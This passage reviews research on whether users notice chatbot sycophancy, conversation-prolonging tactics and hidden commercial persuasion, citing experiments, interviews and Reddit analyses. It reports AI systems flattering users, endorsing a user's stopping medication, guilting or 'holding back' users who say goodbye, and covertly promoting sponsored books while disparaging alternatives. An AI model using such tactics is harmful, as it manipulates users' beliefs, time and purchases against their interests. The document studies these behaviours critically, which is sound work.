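The people who called the critical model objective were also mistaken, because its instructions in the live chat were to treat the user's conduct as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user said. With both models, then, at least some participants mistook a verdict fixed in advance for an impartial one. The finding about trust is also harder to interpret, because the study compared the sycophantic model only with one that condemned people. The researchers left out a neutral model because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

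Sycophancy may affect people more when the adviser seems objective. In the second experiment, replies that took the user's side had larger effects on people who thought the adviser was more objective. But the researchers did not vary how objective the adviser seemed, so some people may have called it objective because it had already persuaded them.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues reported that people discussing politics with chatbots saw sycophantic ones as unbiased and ones that challenged their views as highly biased. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots also left people with more extreme and more certain opinions. People seem to judge neutrality by their own position, so a user watching for bias is likely to suspect a chatbot that disagrees with them and overlook one that is sycophantic.

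Unlike the experiments on quarrels, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included an ordinary chatbot. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions. They first measured how often each version ended with the right answer when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong one. The figure was 82% for the objective version, 60% for the default, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

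They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each person used only one version. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version lower than each of the others for respect and satisfaction, and lower than the default for trust. Its average respect rating was 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. The default's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version.

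Naveed and Fain found that people gave no detectably lower ratings to a chatbot instructed to put agreement ahead of accuracy than to an ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. The ordinary chatbot may also have been too similar to serve as a contrast, since it matched the user's stated opinion 72% of the time in a test where 50% would be neutral. Participants did not see the sycophantic versions give up correct answers, because the accuracy test was separate and the policy questions have no agreed answers.

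The objective version's low ratings may reflect its manner as much as its disagreement, since the researchers did not vary the two separately. It also left people less confident in their opinion after 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the default, which probably also lowered its ratings. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably, and users have little reason to look for sycophancy that does them no visible harm.

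### Why praise is easier to spot than agreement

People can recognise sycophancy very well when asked about it. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants read a conversation between a chatbot and another person and rated the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". Chatbots instructed to flatter and agree scored far higher than those instructed to challenge the user (d = 2.32). A difference that large puts the average score in the sycophantic group above about 99% of scores in the other group. A replication with new conversations gave a smaller but still very large difference (d = 1.57).

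Unlike someone in the middle of a chat, these readers knew from the questionnaire what to look for and were judging praise meant for someone else. Research on human flattery suggests that the second advantage matters, since onlookers are usually quicker than targets to suspect a flatterer. The study does not show how much each advantage contributed, because no participant rated their own conversation.

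The scale also separates kinds of sycophancy that relate differently to trust. The more a chatbot seemed to flatter and curry favour, the less readers trusted it, with correlations of −0.26 in one study and −0.34 in the next (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship). Enthusiasm went with higher trust (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had practically no relationship with trust (−0.01 and 0.02), though readers could see it well enough to rate it.

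Sun and Wang found a compatible result in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a 2025 experiment with 224 people that varied friendliness and sycophancy separately. Agreeing with the user made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but made a less friendly chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker effect in the same direction, with sycophancy raising people's trust in the model's integrity less when its tone was warm. They detected no effect of tone on how much the reply changed people's view of the dispute.

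In their daily lives, a few of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment already associated an upbeat, agreeable tone with wrong answers and became more careful when they encountered it. This habit helps with a chatbot that gushes, but not with one that calmly accepts a false premise. If a developer removes the compliments but not the agreement, users may trust the chatbot more and find its sycophancy harder to notice.

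### With an honest answer alongside

Users do not always notice flattery, even under favourable conditions. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 frequent chatbot users, aged 19 to 29, about eleven short scenarios. Each showed a user's request with two replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in random order. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. The table gives the results for six of the scenarios.

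| What the manipulative reply did | Participants who flagged it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Turned sexual with a 14-year-old while playing a Disney princess | 31 |
| Added products and prices to an answer about bedroom lighting | 31 |
| Claimed to be a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Explained a simple coding error at great length | 19 |
| Made an extravagant guess at the user's IQ | 17 |
| Summarised an article from behind a paywall | 15 |

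Participants readily flagged replies that broke a strong social rule or openly pushed a product. The product scenario was easy because nobody had asked for a shopping list and the neutral reply didn't include one. It therefore provides little evidence about whether people who did want to buy something would notice an answer that subtly placed one brand ahead of another.

Half of the participants did not flag the flattery. Many took lavish compliments for politeness, since they expected an assistant to be nice. Others focused on whether the reply answered the question, or assumed the AI knew better than they did. One participant, who claimed almost no understanding of how AI works, said she would believe without any specific evidence that she was in the top 1–2%. Across all scenarios, however, people who rated their understanding of AI highly did not clearly recognise more manipulation.

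Agreement could seem kind even when it was dangerous. In one scenario, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual path, and in the manipulative reply the chatbot said it was proud of them. One participant found this "heart-warming". She then read the neutral reply, which recommended seeing a doctor and which a user in an ordinary conversation would not have seen. After reading it, she began to wonder whether the user might be doing something wrong, and then felt deceived by the first reply.

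Showing participants a second reply is one reason why such a study overstates how often people notice manipulation in daily life. It is easier to see that one reply contains praise and the other doesn't than to judge whether a single reply contains too much. The interviewer's question, which participants heard eleven times, also told them that manipulation was possible. They were judging replies to an imaginary user, so they didn't have to question praise of themselves. Finally, the recognition rates count only the manipulative replies, so a participant who suspected every reply could have scored eleven out of eleven. To measure how well people can tell manipulative replies from others, a study must also count how often they wrongly suspect the others.

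Shi and colleagues also give two conflicting overall results. They report that participants recognised about 7.5 of the eleven patterns on average (68%), but also that participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 cases (83%). The counts for individual patterns fit the lower figure better. The interviewer explained the pattern to anyone who had seen nothing wrong, so the higher figure may include people who then changed their minds. Elsewhere they count 25 people, not 17, as having recognised the flattery.

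The study may understate what people notice, because the interviewer asked about manipulation, and a person can see that a compliment is exaggerated without thinking it manipulative. One participant called flattery "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Someone with the same opinion but a stricter idea of manipulation would have said no, and the study would have counted them as failing to recognise the flattery. Of the 25 people the paper counts as recognising the flattery, eight still preferred the flattering reply. Only one of 31 preferred the reply with the products.

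Participants who recognised manipulation did not always hold the company responsible. In the false counsellor scenario, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For a reply with apparently invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user in the flattery scenario, and one said that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. Others said that disclaimers left the company in a grey area, or that they did not know whom to blame. A person can therefore notice that something is wrong with an answer without connecting it to a commercial motive.

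### Knowing the subject and wanting the truth

Knowledge of the subject, like open praise or an answer to compare with, should help users notice sycophancy. One student who worked with Bo and colleagues' chatbots said that wrong information is easy to identify in a field one knows well, but that they couldn't really tell during the experiment. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict which students noticed the sycophancy, but all the students were near-beginners, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts.

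A little knowledge of a subject can make sycophancy harder to notice. One student was sure that a program was not fitting its training data too closely, because the data had only six features. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability because it had insisted on the point. People who are confidently wrong don't recognise excessive agreement, because to do so they would have to at least suspect that their own view is wrong.

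Some users also expect a chatbot to warn them of mistakes. Another student, who had stopped taking questions to teaching staff, believed that a chatbot should correct anyone who is wrong. Users who assume this may take a chatbot's failure to object as evidence that they are right. That would be reasonable with a good tutor, but a sycophantic chatbot may not object even when the user is wrong.

Having a stake in an accurate answer should also help users notice sycophancy, though none of these experiments varied how much participants had to lose. In interviews by Shi and colleagues, which offer some indirect support, people often became suspicious when a reply got in the way of what they wanted, for example by burying a simple correction under unnecessary explanation. Flattery and agreement rarely get in the way, at least not immediately.

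Having a stake in the outcome can also distract users from noticing sycophancy. The students wanted a working program, but one reported being too absorbed in the problem to see any difference between the chatbots. People also often want a particular answer as well as an accurate one. Someone asking a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may want to know who was at fault, but would usually prefer it to be the friend. The man with the food truck is risking his savings, so he has good reason to want the true running costs. But he also wants to buy the truck, and if the chatbot accepts his figure, he can go ahead that afternoon.

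## Whether users notice tactics that prolong a conversation

Users can sometimes spot flattery in a single reply. A tactic that prolongs use is harder to spot, because it may consist entirely of helpful replies. Suppose a man with a food truck asks what a street-trading licence costs. The chatbot tells him and offers to draft the application. He accepts, and it then offers to compare insurers. An hour later he is choosing a colour for the awning. Each offer made sense after the one before it. To suspect anything, he would have to notice that the chatbot keeps ending its answers with another offer, and remember that it did the same in an earlier conversation.

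### Helpful questions and hidden goals

A chatbot's question can help a user learn and also keep them talking, which can benefit a company that sells advertising. *What Makes a Question Curious? (2026)* examines questions that models asked in several collections of chat logs. Users tended to write longer replies and explore the topic further after questions that expressed curiosity than after other questions, though the results varied between collections.

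*EUDAIMONIA (2026)*, a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, uses a language model to check conversations for anything that extends them, encourages return visits or fosters dependence beyond what the user asked for. Its checklist includes cliffhangers, topics left open for next time, attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away, and "I'm always here for you", which a kind friend might also say. Users usually don't have a checklist or transcript in mind when they judge a conversation, as the model does.

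People can sometimes catch padding within one answer, as just over half of Shi and colleagues' participants did, but a pattern across many conversations is harder to notice. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs (2026)* analyses the logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had fed delusions. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have prolonged these conversations, or people who already wanted to keep talking may have been more likely to express romantic interest. Finding the pattern took a statistical analysis of the logs, and few users will reread their own.

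In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) tested more directly what people notice over time. They built a companion chatbot called Day, and 22 adults chatted with it for about a month, averaging nine sessions each. Hidden instructions made Day keep digging into a topic in some periods, and act bored and change the subject in others. Eleven participants felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda, largely because it asked so many questions. One said she felt "pushed". Four others liked its initiative, and one of them thought it asked better follow-up questions than people do.

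In interviews afterwards, the researchers showed participants excerpts from other people's conversations with Day. Many then began to wonder whether replies they had taken as personal were part of a programmed pattern. The researchers then revealed Day's instructions and its goals for each participant, and all 22 saw their earlier conversations differently. One said he'd had "no clue" that Day had goals.

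With so few participants, the share who would sense an agenda could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Day's instructions also aimed at depth or variety rather than keeping people online. But the excerpts let participants see what the chatbot does with other people, which ordinary users can't.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Prolonging tactics should be easiest to notice just after a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this moment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to respond.

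The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app's character before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Their abstract describes these as 1,200 "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. Two of the researchers read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six kinds, with very high agreement.

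Across five of the six apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, produced none, so companion apps can evidently operate without such replies. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, but one app is too few to show that this purpose is the reason. The audit also doesn't establish whether the other companies designed the manipulative replies or whether they emerged in training.

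De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. The software then told them to choose and send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on those in the apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

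| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | 2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 17 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back by force | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 16 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 14 | 60 |
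| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 11 | 48 |
| Pleads that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 10 | 70 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some replies fit two categories. They exclude a sixth category, in which the app ignored the goodbye (3%).

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply and led them to write more messages and words. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent about sixteen times as many messages as those who received a neutral goodbye, largely because the neutral group sent almost none. They also stayed about 80 seconds longer (d = 1.02), which is a short delay, but an app can repeat it every evening.

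The experiment probably differs from real use because the software told participants to say goodbye. They had not decided to leave, and someone who needed to be somewhere else might be harder to keep talking. The hint also has an advantage over the other replies because it leaves something unsaid. Anyone who wants to hear it has to stay and will usually send at least one more message.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

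After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the extra time, messages and words that followed the hint. Anger accounted for part of the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with angry people sending a quick retort and leaving. Guilt and expected enjoyment accounted for none of the increase. Participants gave these ratings after they had stayed or left, so some who stayed may have inferred from staying that they had been curious.

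A further experiment with 1,160 people supports the claim about curiosity. The hint made people stay longer, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but expected enjoyment was about 57 with or without it.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, participants said again that they were leaving. Many were polite (42.8%), even when the chatbot begged. One told it, "You have been more than enough." So some of what the experiment counts as engagement was people trying to leave. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include these too, though it might not consider that a mistake.

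People can resent a tactic and still stay longer, and the clearest example is pretended force. The chatbot Jessie wrote that it was grabbing the user by the arm. About a third of the conversations that continued after this reply contained a hostile reaction, such as "Are you threatening me?" Yet people who received it stayed for about a minute on average, four times as long as after a neutral goodbye. Psychologists use the term reactance for resistance to a perceived attempt to limit or steer one's choices. Here, users resisted by sending more messages, which prolonged the conversation even though they had noticed the tactic.

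People who read the exchanges rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but only three made them significantly more inclined to quit. The hint was not one of the three. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such subtle tactics may prolong use without users detecting them. But these readers rated even the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they apparently noticed it and didn't much mind.

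But nobody was trying to keep those readers from leaving. The people who chatted with Jessie did not rate how manipulative it was, so the experiments never show the same person judging a reply manipulative and then staying because of it. The hostile messages come closest to showing this. An intention to quit an imaginary app is also a weak guide to whether people delete a real one.

### More attached after weeks of use

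Regular users have more chances to notice a chatbot's tactics, but also more time to grow fond of it. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters in twelve sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot sessions. The researchers chose topics where a chatbot's approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

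People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral one, and the feeling grew faster over the three weeks. It grew even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. Participants noticed the approval and still felt increasingly understood, since their ratings of how much the chatbot validated and challenged them matched what the researchers had intended.

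By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its contact with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than one of the study's main outcomes. If the effect is real, users cannot notice it for themselves, because they have no neutral group to compare themselves with. A woman who finds talking to her sister slightly less satisfying than it was last month will probably think her sister is the reason.

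The number of sessions was fixed, so this trial can't show whether sycophancy makes people use a chatbot more. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots, unlabelled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

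The appeal of a warm chatbot may fade, however. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions for a conversation every weekday over four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

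Attachment, however, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. The ratings rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose access. Users of the warm versions also became more interested in future AI companionship. Four weeks with a warm version had no detectable benefit for their emotional or social health.

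Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood as the weeks went by, while those in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt more understood. The trials used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain the difference.

Trials can also hide a minority of heavy users. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people and two outcomes related to prolonged use: emotional dependence (distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences).

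Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above what the researchers had asked for, but one participant averaged almost 28. After the first week, dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and problematic use averaged 1.20 on a scale that also starts at 1. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, even after accounting for their earlier scores. They chose to spend the extra time, so loneliness may have increased their use as much as use increased their loneliness. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it.

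The first version of the paper also reported that voice and topic affected these outcomes. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the conditions they had assigned. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show what four weeks of use did to the average person. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion study of more than 3 million conversations, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs they looked for, so an average over all users is a poor guide to these people.

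The longest follow-up concerns people who had chosen to use a companion app. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, of whom 108 had stopped using it. The most intensive users at the start were the most likely to continue, and they later used chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, which the researchers link to less time with people in person, although lonely people may simply use companions more. Almost two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey.

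These studies mostly track attachment and show little evidence that regular use makes people wary. The 108 who left Character.AI may have grown suspicious, or they may have been bored or busy. Within a month, eight of the 22 participants in Yun and colleagues' study found Day "fake" when it kept returning to the same topics, but 13 became more confident and open when it remembered details about them. Repetition may therefore make a chatbot seem fake, and a chatbot with a better memory would repeat itself less.

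### Use that people endorse and use that they regret

A long conversation is not necessarily bad. Two people might each keep talking to a companion app for twenty minutes after saying goodnight. One can't sleep and is glad of the company, while the other is exhausted at work the next day and wishes she had put the phone down. The app's records would look the same for both. A user endorses her use on reflection if she would still want to have spent the time that way, knowing how the chatbot kept her there and what she gave up.

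Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting separately, which comes closer to this distinction than counting minutes does. In their trial, 23.0% of participants became sadder to end conversations while rating the chatbot as less likeable and engaging. Random variation in the ratings would put some people in this group anyway, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the percentage. For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11. But people can want something more and like it less without regretting it, as many do with an old television series they have no wish to give up.

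To measure regret, researchers could ask users at the start of a session how long they mean to stay, record how long they do stay, and ask the next day whether they are glad. They would also need to assign the tactic at random, since people regret some of their free time whatever they do with it. In an invented example, 1,000 users get a neutral goodbye, 100 of them stay for another ten minutes, and 20 of those regret it. Another 1,000 get a hint that they will miss something, 300 stay, and 140 regret it. The hint has added 200 people who stayed and 120 who regret staying. So people regret 60% of the use that the tactic added, although only 47% of everyone who stayed after the hint regrets it. (This assumes that the hint doesn't change how people feel if they would have stayed anyway.)

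Self-reported regret is also an imperfect measure. Some people say they regret time on a screen because they think they should, while others may say a long conversation was time well spent only because the chatbot charmed them. Researchers could check these answers against behaviour by letting users turn the tactic off and recording who does, and who later turns it back on.

Researchers could also explain the tactic first and then ask users about it, much as Yun and colleagues did at the end of their study. Their participants reacted differently to what they learned. One woman concluded that the chatbot, Day, had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another participant was glad Day had goals, because without them he might have been "talking to a wet blanket". He also said he would rather not know how it worked, because he would then constantly be "looking for, like, hooks".

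## When users attribute the behaviour to commercial interests

A user who notices that a chatbot keeps praising her, or keeps ending its answers with another offer, might attribute this to the company's commercial interests. She might also blame the chatbot's training, its excessive politeness or her own questions. Many users discuss such explanations on Reddit, and Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied these discussions in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*.

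### How Reddit users catch ChatGPT flattering them

The researchers chose r/ChatGPT, a forum with 11.2 million members and no connection to OpenAI. On 1 January 2026 they searched it for 73 terms, such as "flattery" and "agreeableness", and kept the results from July to December 2025. This gave them 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 people. They read some of these closely to identify themes, then counted keywords across the whole collection to estimate how common each theme was. (They paraphrased every quotation so that nobody could trace the writer.)

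Many users recognised sycophancy by stock phrases, such as the openings "Beautiful" and "Perfect" and closing offers that begin "Would you like me to". Some took these offers for an attempt to keep them engaged. Others tested ChatGPT deliberately. One person who relied on it for a start-up gave it weak business ideas on purpose, and it approved them. Such tests show roughly how often ChatGPT praises bad ideas, and users can run them without knowing the company's motives. Users also put the same question to Claude or Gemini, checked answers in books, compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or asked a question twice with different slants to see whether the answer changed to match.

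Some users were irritated that compliments delayed the answer, while others worried that ChatGPT would support people in harmful decisions or in cutting off their friends. By keyword count, positive feelings about the behaviour were about as common as negative ones (9.96% and 9.46% of the discussion). People who were isolated or dealing with trauma often valued the affirmation, and one user who claimed to work in mental health defended it as healing.

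Users also changed how they used ChatGPT. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions or prompts meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. One user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general, without mentioning that you felt ill after eating one. Some users had learned to skip the compliments, while others had moved to another chatbot or no longer discussed personal matters with AI.

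These percentages can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users, because the people in the collection chose to write about the subject, and someone who has never noticed sycophancy has no reason to post about it. The search terms also included "letter", "press" and "attitude", which must have brought in many comments about other things. Noshin and colleagues call the counts estimates and warn that Reddit users tend to be younger, more Western and more technically skilled than other people. The study is better evidence of the range of users' explanations than of how common each one is.

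### Training, business or the user's own fault

Some Reddit users attributed sycophancy to training, pointing out that people who rate answers prefer agreement, or that the model learned from the writing of a society that likes to please. Keywords for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses such ratings, appeared in only about 0.05% of the discussion, or roughly 70 posts and comments, though this count will miss people who made the same point in plain words.

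Others thought that OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable to attract subscribers and keep them engaged. Noshin and colleagues attribute this theory to "many users" but give no count. One user compared chatbots to social media, where companies design features to hold people's attention. Another cited the standing instructions for an earlier version of GPT-4o, which included a direction to "match the user's vibe". If the instructions are genuine, they show that OpenAI deliberately asked for one kind of agreeable behaviour, but not that it did so for money. A company might also want its chatbot to match a user's tone because people find that pleasant.

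A third group held users responsible. They thought ChatGPT reflects whatever people put into it, so a person who asks a leading question should expect agreement. One user thought that all users' preferences shape the responses each person gets, which is roughly true if the developer trains the model on thumbs-up ratings.

Both explanations can be true, but they lead users to different remedies. Users who blame their own questions will rephrase them, but if they blame the company, they may distrust every answer, however they phrase the question.

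Believing that chatbots flatter by design can also lead people to overcorrect. ChatGPT's encouragement had convinced one Reddit user that a project would succeed. After learning from other people that the people-pleasing was intentional, the user lost all motivation and gave up the project. But flattery is not evidence that a project is bad, and the user could have gone back to the opinion they held before asking ChatGPT.

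### Why a machine may escape suspicion

People may be slower to suspect selfish motives in a machine than in a person. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) compared how consumers respond to offers from AI agents and from humans. Consumers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI, but they responded more favourably to a human when the offer was better than expected.

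Garvey and colleagues explain both results by the intentions that consumers inferred. Consumers did not see the AI as selfish when the offer favoured the seller, or as kind when it favoured the customer. For example, a traveller who is quoted a surprisingly high price for a train ticket may suspect a clerk of steering her towards the expensive train, but if a machine quotes the same price, she may assume that tickets simply cost that much.

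The researchers also found that making an AI agent more humanlike led people to see stronger intentions in it. A companion app with a name and a face may therefore arouse more suspicion than a plain assistant. But people may suspect the character rather than the company that could profit from longer conversations. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people protested to the companion Jessie when it pretended to hold them back.

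People also mention neutrality when explaining why they ask chatbots for advice. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's reasons for using or avoiding chatbots, at least nine participants described AI as unbiased, neutral, logical or objective. Some contrasted it with people, whom they expected to be biased about gender and sexuality. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Li in which people thought algorithmic decisions were less driven by self-interest than human decisions.

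These expectations are partly reasonable, since a chatbot is not jealous of anyone's partner and has no place in the family to defend. But an adviser with no stake in a quarrel can still favour whichever side is asking. Users who think of bias as prejudice may also not consider that it can come from a company's interest in revenue.

The company also takes no visible part in the conversation and charges for the subscription on another day, so users have to think beyond the exchange to suspect a commercial motive. Even people who see that an answer is manipulative do not always suspect one, and some of Shi and colleagues' participants blamed the model or the user.

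Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day and that more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. According to Ground News' summary of the survey, which covered 5,119 adults, 59% doubt that American companies will develop AI responsibly. This distrust of the industry may have more to do with jobs or safety than with whom a chatbot's answers serve, and a person who shares it can still take a chatbot's advice about dishwashers at face value.

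*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a much smaller survey, from April 2025, that asked directly about advertising. Of the 48 participants, 56.3% expected advertisements in chatbots' responses within a year, and only 12.5% expected none. One participant who was aware of the commercial motive still predicted that people would often miss hidden advertisements because they trust AI.

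### A chatbot that promotes books

An experiment from early 2026 tested something close to this prediction. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 well-liked titles. Three quarters of the participants used AI assistants at least a few times a week, so few were new to chatbots.

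The software randomly selected one in five of the books shown to each person and marked them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest. One group used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. The other four groups used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

For one of these groups, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's neutral descriptions. For another, the researchers instructed it to push people towards sponsored books and never to admit it. A third group used the same chatbot, but the researchers warned them beforehand that it would promote some products and labelled each of those products "Sponsored". For the last group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade subtly enough that nobody would notice.

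Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books that the system seemed to favour.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Share of the books they picked out that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
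| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Chatbot that persuades subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

If sponsorship had made no difference, about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book. The search engine's placement barely changed that share, and replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot had no significant effect. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect, and the five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

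The persuading chatbot praised the sponsored books lavishly and talked the others down, often by attaching warnings to them or describing them so flatly that they sounded dull. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than an unsponsored one. People were more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot was especially unenthusiastic about the alternatives. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused people's choices. Still, a reader watching only for gushing descriptions could have missed how the chatbot made the other books less appealing.

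### Few noticed, but those who did were usually right

Most people who spoke to the persuading chatbot noticed nothing wrong. The 22.3% who reported bias may overstate how many recognised the persuasion, because about 11% reported bias when the chatbot only used neutral descriptions. Persuasion added only about 12 percentage points to the share reporting bias. Some people who saw neutral descriptions may have reacted to the order of the books, which did favour sponsors, but in the search group the books that people picked out were sponsored hardly more often than chance would predict.

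People who noticed the persuasion were good at locating it. Four fifths of the books they picked out were sponsored, compared with about a fifth expected from random guessing. The main difficulty was therefore becoming suspicious at all. The subtle chatbot made this harder, with only 14.6% of people noticing bias, not significantly more than with neutral descriptions. Its subtlety made it less effective, but it still steered far more people than the neutral chatbot did.

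Salvi and colleagues did not ask people why they thought the chatbot was biased. A participant who answered yes may have thought that somebody had paid for the recommendation, that the chatbot had misunderstood her taste, or that it had learned from people who like thrillers. The share who suspected a sponsor could therefore be well below 22.3%.

### What the labels changed

The warning and labels told people about the motive outright, and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The fall of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. But this leaves open how large the true effect might be, which a confidence interval shows better. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, was 2.4 points for the unlabelled group and 2.5 for the labelled one:

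standard error of the difference = √(2.4² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.47

95% interval = −5.7 ± 1.96 × 3.47 ≈ −12.5 to +1.1

The labels may therefore have had no effect, or they may have cut sponsored choices by as much as 12 percentage points. A cut of that size would matter to a bookseller, but nearly half of the participants would still choose a sponsored book, far more than with a neutral chatbot. Even at best, the labels would have only a modest effect against a chatbot that actively promotes sponsored books.

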